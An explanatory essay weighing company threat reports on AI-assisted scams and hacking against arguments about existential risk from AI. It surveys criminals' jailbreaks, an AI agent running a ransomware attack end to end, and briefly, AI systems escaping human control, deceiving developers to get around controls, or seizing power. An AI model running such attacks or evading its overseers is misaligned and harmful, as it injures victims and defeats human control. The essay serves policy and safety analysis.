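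Anthropic has also analysed a broader group, the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of that analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. This figure shows what banned hackers wanted from AI, but not how often their tools worked or how many other hackers never tried AI.

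### Old scams, done faster

OpenAI drew a more modest conclusion from the same kind of evidence in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). By then it had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including influence campaigns as well as crime. It found that offenders were mostly adding AI to what they already did. Scammers used it mainly as "a scaling and efficiency tool", for translating, writing messages and producing social media posts. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. One Chinese-language phishing group mostly gained better language, faster routine coding and quicker fixes when something failed.

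OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network that the company exposed that July after a lead from WhatsApp. The group was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and also posed as police officers collecting fines. Some workers courted people under false names and then steered them towards fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. ChatGPT helped the group create the characters, write and translate messages, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices.

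The group also used ChatGPT to run its office. Staff used it to draft internal announcements, translate messages between colleagues, and keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They also used it to make adverts for "chatter" jobs, which promised flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape, which suggests that some of the people running the scams were victims of trafficking. AI may have made a multilingual workforce easier to manage and control, but it hadn't replaced that workforce, since the operators were still recruiting people to chat.

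OpenAI thinks the group may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but these estimates come from the scammers' own messages and OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

Other scammers have gone further with automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Cambodian operation that advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted anyone who clicked on the advert. Human "mentors" later used ChatGPT to write messages pressing victims for larger and larger payments. The scammers targeted their adverts with keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". OpenAI concluded that how a scam reaches people plays a significant part in its success, however much AI the scammers use.

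OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. That is encouraging, but the ratio doesn't measure harm. A customer might ask about one suspicious text, while a scammer might use a single translated script on hundreds of people.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic also says that criminals are using familiar methods and that the main change is in cost. The companies differ over whether cheaper labour makes criminals more capable, which depends on whether those criminals could already afford the labour. Timing also matters, because OpenAI reached its verdict on hacking in October 2025, before most of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, and its July 2026 case concerns scams rather than hacking.

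### Ability without skill

Security technologist Bruce Schneier's July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* gives a more general reason to expect AI to make criminals more dangerous. Schneier distinguishes skill, which is what a person has learned to do, from ability, which is what the person can get done. For most of history the two were nearly the same. Computers separated them, because a skilled person could write an attack into a program that unskilled people, whom hackers called "script kiddies", could run. As these programs spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is now widening the gap between skill and ability much faster.

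Script kiddies have used ready-made tools for decades, so how much AI adds depends on how reliably it can adapt an attack for someone who doesn't understand what has gone wrong. A script follows its author's plan and tends to fail on a system that the author didn't foresee. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar system, work out why an attempt failed and try something else. Anthropic describes this in the ShinyHunters cases, where operators left the details of each victim's network to the model. The beginners on the forums mostly found that AI couldn't adapt attacks for them, though many of them were using older chatbots rather than agents.

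Schneier also argues that learning a dangerous skill usually changes the person who learns it. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to destroy bridges, but very few do so, because years of training also teach a professional ethic. Someone who gets the ability from a machine skips that education. One reader of his blog thought instead that people who want to do harm are rarely willing to study for a decade, and another pointed out that teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous. If either is right, training keeps dangerous people out rather than reforming them, but AI would still let them get around it.

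This part of the argument applies much better to poisoning or advanced hacking than to fraud, because running a romance scam never required a long professional education.

Schneier expects refusals and monitoring by the big AI companies to delay criminals by a few months at best, because people will share open models that have neither. He says these models are already "just as good" as the leading ones, which is hard to reconcile with forum members' complaints that local models were slow and weak. But his argument only requires an open model to become good enough for a particular crime, and none of the hacking or scam cases that Anthropic described involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

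Another reader objected that a huge increase in unskilled attackers wouldn't matter, since a defence that stops one will stop them all. That would be true if they all ran the same script against the same well-protected system, but it is much less reassuring if each attacker's AI can adapt, or if many of the new targets are small organisations that nobody previously thought worth attacking.

### What the companies' cases can prove

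Anthropic chose its cases for being notable, but even a few such cases can prove that something is possible. If one activist can get inside 14 organisations, an attack on that scale no longer needs a team, however rare such people are. The cases can't show how often such attacks happen. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that security experts largely applauded the report but that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. To judge how often attackers succeed, readers would also need to know how many people tried something similar with Claude and failed.

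Anthropic goes beyond its evidence when it says that defenders should assume these capabilities are available to anyone motivated to use them. Many forum members were motivated and still failed, so the assumption doesn't describe criminals accurately, though it may be sensible advice for a company protecting its network.

Each AI company also sees only its own users, so the reports probably miss a lot of crime. Offenders switch between models, and some run open ones on their own machines. The dating-app studio used several companies' models for different jobs, and Anthropic could describe the whole arrangement only because it had found the studio's accounts. But companies can't follow most operations once the criminal leaves the chat. OpenAI's February 2026 report says that assessing the impact of scams "requires care" because the scammers' own inputs are a primary source. Scammers may well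 exaggerate when they report to a boss.

Outsiders can confirm that some of the reported attacks took place, but only the AI company can tell from its logs how much of the work the model did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a largely automated attack. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* recounts how independent security researchers then disputed how unprecedented the attack was. Martin points out that the September 2026 report includes technical traces that security teams can look for in their own networks, which similar OpenAI reporting lacked. Other organisations have also confirmed parts of some cases. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic linked to Russian spies, and the FBI had warned about a scam involving fake law firms that OpenAI later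 exposed.

Both companies have a stake in what they report. Anthropic sells the model it describes, so a report about formidable criminals also advertises the product. OpenAI benefits from finding that its models added nothing new, because that limits its responsibility. But Anthropic also published several failures of its own safeguards, which a company interested only in publicity would have left out.

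The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Anthropic defines uplift as the difference between harm with AI and harm without it, but its cases mostly describe only the harm with AI. The report describes the takeover of a company's cloud systems in three hours, for example, but doesn't say how long the same people took before they had Claude. Chat records also don't reliably show what a person can't do alone. Plenty of good programmers now ask a model for code they could write themselves, and in the logs they might look as dependent as the ransomware seller. The evidence on the North Korean workers is harder to dismiss, because they seemed to need help with even the simplest parts of their jobs.

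Defenders of these reports can fairly reply that a controlled trial is impossible, because nobody can randomly assign criminals to use AI or go without. They can also point out that thieves steal AI keys and sell them through brokers, and that one group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly ran on another model and stole the buyers' login details. People seldom go to such trouble for something useless. But many buyers in this market are ordinary users in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and a criminal's willingness to pay shows only that the criminal expects some benefit.

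Refusals can partly substitute for a control group because they show what an offender does when a model won't help. OpenAI describes one such case, although it involved a state influence campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Colleagues may have planned it by hand, which would mean AI wasn't necessary, or they may have used one of the Chinese models the user also mentioned, in which case the refusal only moved the work to another model.

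## The view that everyday crime and existential risk are separate problems

Many people think everyday crime and existential risk have little to do with each other, including some who fear extinction and some who consider that fear a fantasy. Even if the AI companies are right that criminals gain a great deal from AI, it wouldn't follow that humanity is any closer to extinction.

One reason to treat everyday crime and existential risk as separate problems is the size of the harm. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a recession is local and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal.

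### Many small losses

Nearly all fraud, like car theft, does harm that a country can recover from. Romance scams cost British victims about £106 million a year. If they grew a hundredfold, they would cost roughly £150 per resident a year. That would ruin many victims and be a national scandal, but the country would still have its people, factories and courts.

This argument works best when losses are independent. Hacking losses can happen together, as when the thief in Anthropic's report robbed one software supplier and got data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A society that can absorb a million thefts over a year might not cope if they all happened in one afternoon and the payment system failed too. The argument also depends on the damage being limited to the lost money, and people who expect crime to erode trust and institutions would deny that it is.

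### Criminals need someone to rob

Anyone who steals for money needs victims who are alive and solvent, working banks, and something to spend the proceeds on. The forum data show this dependence on a small scale. Hughes and colleagues found romance scammers complaining that OnlyFans and the agencies that manage its performers were taking their targets, and some of the scammers responded by selling automation to those agencies.

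Thieves need a working economy, which is a good reason to think they won't aim for a catastrophe but a much weaker reason to think they won't cause one. If an attack earns a gang $1 million and does $1 billion of damage to strangers, the gang still profits. Each thief bears almost none of the harm to the economy as a whole, so their shared interest in keeping it working doesn't restrain any one of them. The extortionist Anthropic caught in 2025 attacked healthcare providers and emergency services, which criminals need as much as anyone. Criminals also sell tools to strangers, some of whom may want something other than money.

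### What misuse would have to lead to

People who worry about catastrophe mostly worry about actors other than everyday criminals, such as states, terrorists, or AI systems pursuing their own goals. The most detailed attempt to trace how human misuse of AI could become an existential risk is Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. It covers only catastrophes that follow from human decisions, and excludes those in which an AI acts against its operators.

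Martin found two direct routes. One is a war between great powers, which AI could make more likely by destabilising nuclear deterrence, or deadlier by producing new weapons. Martin rated this route moderately plausible and highly severe. The other is totalitarian rule over most or all of humanity, with surveillance and persuasion so effective that nobody could ever overthrow it. This would count as existential even if everyone survived, because humanity would have lost its future. Martin thought this route less plausible, since totalitarian states have been rare.

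Everyday crime would fit best in a third category, which Martin calls "decay". It covers misinformation, unrest, failing infrastructure and other harms that weaken a society without a single decisive disaster. Martin considers decay very plausible but mostly not existential, because there is no clear path from these harms to extinction, though they might make other dangers worse.

One of Martin's decay scenarios begins with something close to ordinary hacking. A hacker collective backed by a rogue state releases an adaptive virus against another country's financial services, in retaliation rather than for profit. The virus spreads through AI systems that much of the world relies on. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and economies collapse. Recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild or replace the damaged systems, but the experts survive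 to do this work, so even an attack this large would be a catastrophe rather than an extinction.

The spread of weapons is the exception among the decay scenarios. If AI let small groups make pathogens or launch devastating cyberattacks, and nobody could take that ability back, civilisation might never be safe again. Martin thought this comparable to the war scenarios, and considered bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying weapons in the near term. The analysis therefore separates fraud from existential risk much more clearly than it does hacking.

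The report acknowledges that Martin's ratings come from intuition and initial judgement, and they apply to a world ten to twenty years ahead. The report also draws on a 2019 survey that asked researchers how likely various AI disasters were. In the median answers, about 40% of the probability went to war, misuse and unlisted scenarios, and the rest to AI systems escaping human control. The researchers' median confidence in these estimates was only 2 out of 7. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the most likely existential catastrophes don't require a human criminal.

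### No second attempt

Criminals commit the same kinds of crime repeatedly, which gives defenders a chance to learn. Hughes and colleagues found that even imperfect safeguards helped. After 2024, forum members described how hard it was to find a jailbreak that worked for more than a week. A determined person could usually get past the safeguards eventually, but a criminal business that needs a new jailbreak every week will struggle to grow.

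No one would survive human extinction to learn from it. Bostrom argued that existential risks have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price proposed that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing one heart attack.

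For AI that might end the species, Price suggested the safety record of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That record is about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths:

$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 800$$

Evidence too weak to justify a new fraud law might still be enough to justify precautions against extinction. A fraud researcher can reasonably ask for observed cases while someone worried about extinction acts on expert warnings.

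One objection is that anyone could block anything by describing a bad enough disaster, however unlikely. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like human extinction. But such estimates aren't based on a statistical record, and leading researchers disagree about them, so the strength of Price's reply depends on how good the experts' judgement is.

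The contrast between repeated crimes and unrepeatable disasters also fits extinction better than catastrophe in general. Wars and epidemics have repeatedly killed millions of people, and the survivors have sometimes learned from them. Price also does not want separate communities for the two kinds of risk. Regulators have to deal with both, and their decisions about today's AI may limit their choices later.

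### Two camps that accept the separation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, has complained about "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailing efforts to prevent extinction. A reader quoted this in the comments on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about how present and future harms relate. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears regard AI-written phishing as ordinary cybersecurity, a job for banks, police and security companies.

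People who see the two problems as separate have a reasonable case. Banks have a strong incentive to fight fraud because they lose money to it, whereas nobody earns much by preventing extinction. A company could also stop its model from writing phishing emails, announce that the model was safe, and then build a far more dangerous one. Another commenter on the same post argued that halting AI development would reduce many present harms as well, whereas people who fix those harms one at a time may keep building AI. This case depends on extinction being a serious possibility. If it isn't, this camp is neglecting people who are being harmed now to prevent a disaster that was never a serious threat.

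Hughes and colleagues make the opposite complaint. They say that scenarios in which an AI breaks loose and takes over infrastructure are shaping regulation, even though these are "effectively science fiction". In their view, talk of all-powerful AI helps companies attract investment and encourages rules that only large, established firms can afford to follow. Their advice on cybercrime begins with "don't panic". They want AI companies to keep improving safeguards, and governments to regulate the business models of large platforms and deal with the effects of job losses.

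The best argument for this view is that crime policy should start with what criminals do. Researchers can read criminals' posts and check whether a safeguard makes a tool more expensive or harder to use, but they can't do anything similar for an AI takeover. Officials who picture a rogue superintelligence might also overlook cheap fake nude images or floods of bot accounts, for which the forum evidence of harm is much better.

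A study of forum criminals can't show whether an AI could escape human control, because that depends on what AI systems can do and how they behave. Hughes and colleagues wrote that there was little sign of current language models being on a path to escape, but their original data stopped at the end of 2025. A model has since completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute's interim director described. That doesn't show that AI will escape, but it is a reason to keep studying the risk rather than dismiss it as "science fiction". Frightening stories about AI could be true even though AI companies may well benefit from them.

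### Carlini's spectrum

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, rejects the idea that people have to choose between worrying about everyday crime and worrying about existential risk. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), written in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, Carlini described concern about AI as a spectrum, from people who want to build AI as fast as possible to those who expect it to kill everyone, an outcome Carlini calls "Doom". On this view, phishing, surveillance, mass unemployment and Doom belong on the same spectrum and differ mainly in how capable AI would have to become to cause them.

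Carlini worries about phishing mostly because a model might do the hours or days of research behind a convincing, personalised scam for a tiny fraction of the price of human labour. In March 2025, Carlini thought that phishing on a huge scale needed models hardly better than those available, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. Doom would require AI that outperformed people at almost everything and could act without their oversight.

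According to Carlini, Doom is both less likely than the other harms and certain to come after them. The first claim follows from the second. If every world that ends in Doom first goes through serious lesser harms, then

$$P(\text{Doom}) \le P(\text{serious lesser harms})$$

This is a sensible reason to begin with the lesser harms, and Carlini hopes that policies against them could later be extended. But we can't infer from the inequality how much a rise in phishing should raise our estimate of Doom, because AI could make phishing almost free and then stop improving.

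Carlini also explains how the approach could fail. If AI went from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, perhaps by rewriting its own code, nobody would have time to learn from the earlier harms. Even with enough time, people might get used to those harms instead of learning from them.

The spectrum does not really refute the arguments for separation. A fraudster and a rogue AI are still different actors doing different things, and stopping one needn't stop the other. But both threats come from the same technology, so anyone who expects AI to keep improving has reason to care about both. In a later essay, *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) made this point explicit by comparing the two camps to protesters outside a coal plant, some angry about the soot on their homes and others about the climate. Soot and global warming are separate problems, but both groups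 have reason to object to burning coal.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out crime?

The distinction would matter more in practice if attention to one problem took attention away from the other. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was doing harm now. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took a similar view and included cyberattacks among the near-term problems that policymakers shouldn't be distracted from. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that fear of extinction diverts policy attention and funding.

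Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a more specific accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril points out that government documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission warned of extinction and, in the same speech, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that months later the president pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This order of events fits the distraction theory, but would also fit ordinary lobbying or a fear of falling behind the United States.

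The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

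Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how much they would matter. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
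| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts, though only one of those is statistically clear. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold and did not appear in the larger third study. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently taken them in. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential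 ones.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. The immediate harms in the survey included bias, misinformation and job losses, but not scams. Survey respondents can also rate every danger highly, whereas a police force with one AI specialist has to decide what that person works on.

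Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at winning public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, and that jobs and children had the most.

Politicians and funders could still behave differently from the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong about both individuals and institutions. In comments quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says that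 campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction benefited from each other's efforts in the case of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together. The order is only one example, but it dealt with fraud as well as more dramatic dangers, and extinction talk was supposed to crowd out that kind of policy.

Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on *AI Snake Oil*, who also helped develop the idea of marginal risk, has softened his position too. The book warned against letting existential risk "detract" from immediate harms, and Carlini reports that Kapoor now regrets the word. Carlini thinks researchers working on either problem are really competing with people making AI more capable. He estimated that, at the language-model conference where he gave the talk behind his later essay, about 80% of the papers were about improving models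 and at most 20% had anything to do with safety. He also doubts that researchers are interchangeable, since someone good at studying scams may be no use at studying rogue AI.

Carlini allows that the two causes might conflict in the future. Some people who fear extinction would like every computer chip to report its computations to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. The loss of privacy might be reasonable if it prevented extinction, but extreme if the worst danger were fraud.

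## The view that everyday crime is a warning of larger harm

Carlini expects crimes like phishing to get much worse before AI could cause Doom. Other people treat the crime already happening as a warning, but they can mean different things by that. Some think criminals acquire dangerous abilities before terrorists do, so crime is an early sign of worse harm. Others think fraud shows how well AI companies' safeguards work. Still others think crime does the damage itself, by weakening institutions until they fail. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

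### Criminals as early adopters

The main argument for treating crime as an early indicator is that there are far more thieves than terrorists, and they try far more often. Suppose one in every thousand people who tried to do something dangerous with a new model would succeed. If 50,000 criminals tried, about 50 would succeed, and investigators would probably notice some of them. If 20 terrorists tried, the chance that any would succeed is only about 2%. The ability would therefore probably show up in crime first, even if the terrorists wanted it just as badly.

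Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that existing institutions are fairly good at preventing deliberate, severe harm, but that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause it. AI could also help them avoid detection, and defenders usually take time to adapt. A wave of difficult crimes by people who used to lack the skill would be an early sign that this was happening.

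*The Dangers of LLMs* (2026), a blog post from July, makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that a crisis in one dangerous area, such as weapons, surveillance, drones or persuasion, suggests that others may develop quickly too, and that it is probably a good sign if none of these areas has become a prominent worry by the 2028 US election. It sensibly leaves scams out of this test because they are already a problem, so watching for them would reveal little.

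The record doesn't clearly show that criminals went first, though. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, lists the main AI-run attacks of the previous nine months, starting with those by Chinese state hackers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that these hackers had automated 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The first known ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish, which investigators named JadePuffer, came to light only in July 2026. The extortionist whom Anthropic described in August 2025 came before both, but used less automation. These are publication dates, and the attackers may have started in a different order.

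Hughes and colleagues' account of criminals as copiers would also put states ahead of criminals in gaining new abilities. That weakens but does not refute the argument that everyday crime warns of larger harm. If an ability reaches states first, then criminals, then terrorists, crime can still give early warning of terrorism, but it comes too late to warn of what states can do.

### When an observation is good evidence

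Rising fraud harms its victims, but it may be very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the rise would be if catastrophic abilities were on the way than if they weren't.

Take an analyst who thinks there is a 5% chance that criminals will soon have abilities that could cause a catastrophe (all the numbers here are invented). The analyst then learns that AI-enabled fraud is rising. This was 90% likely if those abilities are coming, but it was also 80% likely if they aren't, because cheap, fluent messages help fraudsters either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

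$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.80} \approx 0.056$$

So the analyst should move from 5% to about 5.6%, which is hardly a change at all. Now suppose the analyst sees a different sign, one that was 60% likely if the abilities are coming and only 15% likely if they aren't:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.15} \approx 0.17$$

The probability more than triples, to about 17%, even though this sign was less likely to appear than rising fraud. It is stronger evidence because it was four times as likely in one case as in the other, while rising fraud was only 1.125 times as likely.

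More reports of the same rise in fraud add little, because ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If the analyst mistakenly treated all ten as independent, the 5% would climb to about 15%.

The 80% figure is invented, but there is good reason to think the real one is high. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that incident reports will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. If twice as many people use AI and the same share misuse it, incidents double even if no model gains a new ability.

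It would be more telling if unskilled people repeatedly completed attacks that used to take an expert. JadePuffer comes closer to this than another rise in phishing does. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says that someone "with no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation. The agent took 31 seconds to rewrite its attack code and carry on. But Morin was describing what an unskilled person might do, and catching several who had done it would provide much stronger evidence.

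The obvious objection is that fraud and mass killing require different abilities. A romance scammer has to persuade someone, while a person trying to start an epidemic has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. It also says that it's hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back, and we can't learn that from fraud statistics.

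Better scams are a sign of better models, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once. This supports the early-indicator argument, but researchers can test a model's abilities directly and don't need to infer them from crime. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates the incident evidence on fraud and cyberattacks as strong, while its evidence on catastrophic risk comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The objection to the early-indicator argument is weaker for hacking, the strongest candidate for an ability that thieves and more dangerous attackers share.

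If fraud didn't rise at all in the invented example, the analyst should cut the 5% to about 2.6%. A rise was likely either way, so the absence of one would be more surprising, and more informative, than a rise.

But this only works if the figures are reliable. If they miss a real rise half the time, flat figures should lower the 5% only to about 4.6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams and fraud are, so a year with no recorded rise would be weak reassurance.

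People can also take comfort from a finding that doesn't cover the group they're worried about. In the University of Edinburgh announcement of the forum study, Ben Collier told industry "don't panic yet" about cybercriminals' use of AI. He also warned that companies and the public were adopting badly secured AI systems, which could expose them to "catastrophic new attacks" that take little effort or skill. Neither remark is about terrorists, who don't appear in the forum data.

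### Fraud as a test of safeguards

Crime might also be a warning about AI companies. A company that can't keep fraudsters from using its model may not be able to keep a terrorist from using it either.

This argument became more important in 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, points out that a company can defend a model by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Companies used the first defence until the spring of 2025. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They now have to stop extremists from misusing the models online and from obtaining the model files. Stein-Perlman doesn't argue from fraud, but if safety depends on safeguards, any evidence that they fail becomes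 more worrying.

How worrying a crime is as a sign of larger harm depends on which safeguard failed. Fraud can be harder to detect than weapons work because the requests look innocent, as the dating-app studio's did, whereas a question about making a pathogen deadlier stands out. A company could therefore miss many scams and still catch most would-be bioterrorists. But if data thieves can spend three weeks running attacks on another company's stolen access key, perhaps a terrorist could too, so the thieves' success is much better evidence about terrorism than an undetected romance scam is.

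A good record against fraud doesn't prove that a company is ready for terrorists either. A system that stopped 95% of scams would be a triumph. But if 20 people made serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and each had a 5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Regulators may never hear about the most informative failures. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's frontier AI law, mostly require companies to report an incident only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's files counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer could discover that its model had helped someone work on a weapon but never learn whether that person caused harm, so it might not have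 to report the incident.

The paper proposes reporting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. SB 53 already requires reporting without confirmed harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

### Harms that add up

People who think crime accumulates into catastrophe treat it as part of the cause rather than as a sign of some other danger. If they are right, rising fraud would matter even if it were no evidence that anyone could build a weapon.

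*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, typically because a superintelligent AI pursues the wrong goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

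In the decisive case, harm spreads from one AI system that affects nearly everything, and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disrupt some part of the economy, politics or the military. These disruptions make each other worse, and each round leaves society less able to correct itself. Society may partly recover between rounds, so a temporary improvement wouldn't refute the theory.

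Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a thought experiment, set in 2040, that includes everyday crime. Criminals break into household devices and steal identities on a large scale, and networks of hijacked devices become powerful enough to attack power grids. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets collapse, riots spread, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

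One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That supports the claim that a crisis can spread, but gives less support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another problem is that the trigger in the thought experiment, a blackout across three continents, would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the years of identity theft contributed.

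Kasirzadeh doesn't claim to know how likely an accumulative catastrophe is, sets no threshold at which social harms become existential, and says researchers still need to test the idea with simulations. But Kasirzadeh concludes that the usual division between social and existential risks is unsound, and that the way social harms compound deserves as much attention as superintelligence.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument from the University of Oxford. Bales breaks the route to catastrophe into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact, and that together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. If $H_1$ to $H_n$ are the harms that each problem would do alone, the claim about interaction is that

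$$H_{\text{together}} \gg H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n$$

This challenges the argument that Britain could absorb even a hundredfold rise in romance scams. That argument covers only one harm and depends on the assumption that everything else keeps working.

Bales's main explanation for the interaction is that some harms use up the capacity society needs to deal with others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals at times had little room for anything else. Frequent disasters can also exhaust people and leave them defeatist. In the case of everyday crime, a police fraud team that could handle 1,000 cases a month would cope if cases rose from 800 to 900. If they then rose to 1,100, an increase of only 22%, the team would fall behind by 100 cases every month.

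According to Bales, inequality and disinformation could also weaken society's response. Unemployed and alienated people may turn against the state, rich people may be too well protected to notice how bad things are, and people who no longer trust the same sources can't agree on what to do.

Bales sees three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Societies could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could take control back. Or an AI could seize power because society had become too weak to stop it. Fraud doesn't lead directly to any of these, though it could help exhaust the institutions that might prevent them. Bales suggests working on concentration of power and society's ability to think and cooperate, rather than on scams.

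Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it will probably happen. The paper explores how things could go wrong, so it sets aside good outcomes, such as AI helping defenders more than hackers. It also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions, at least at first.

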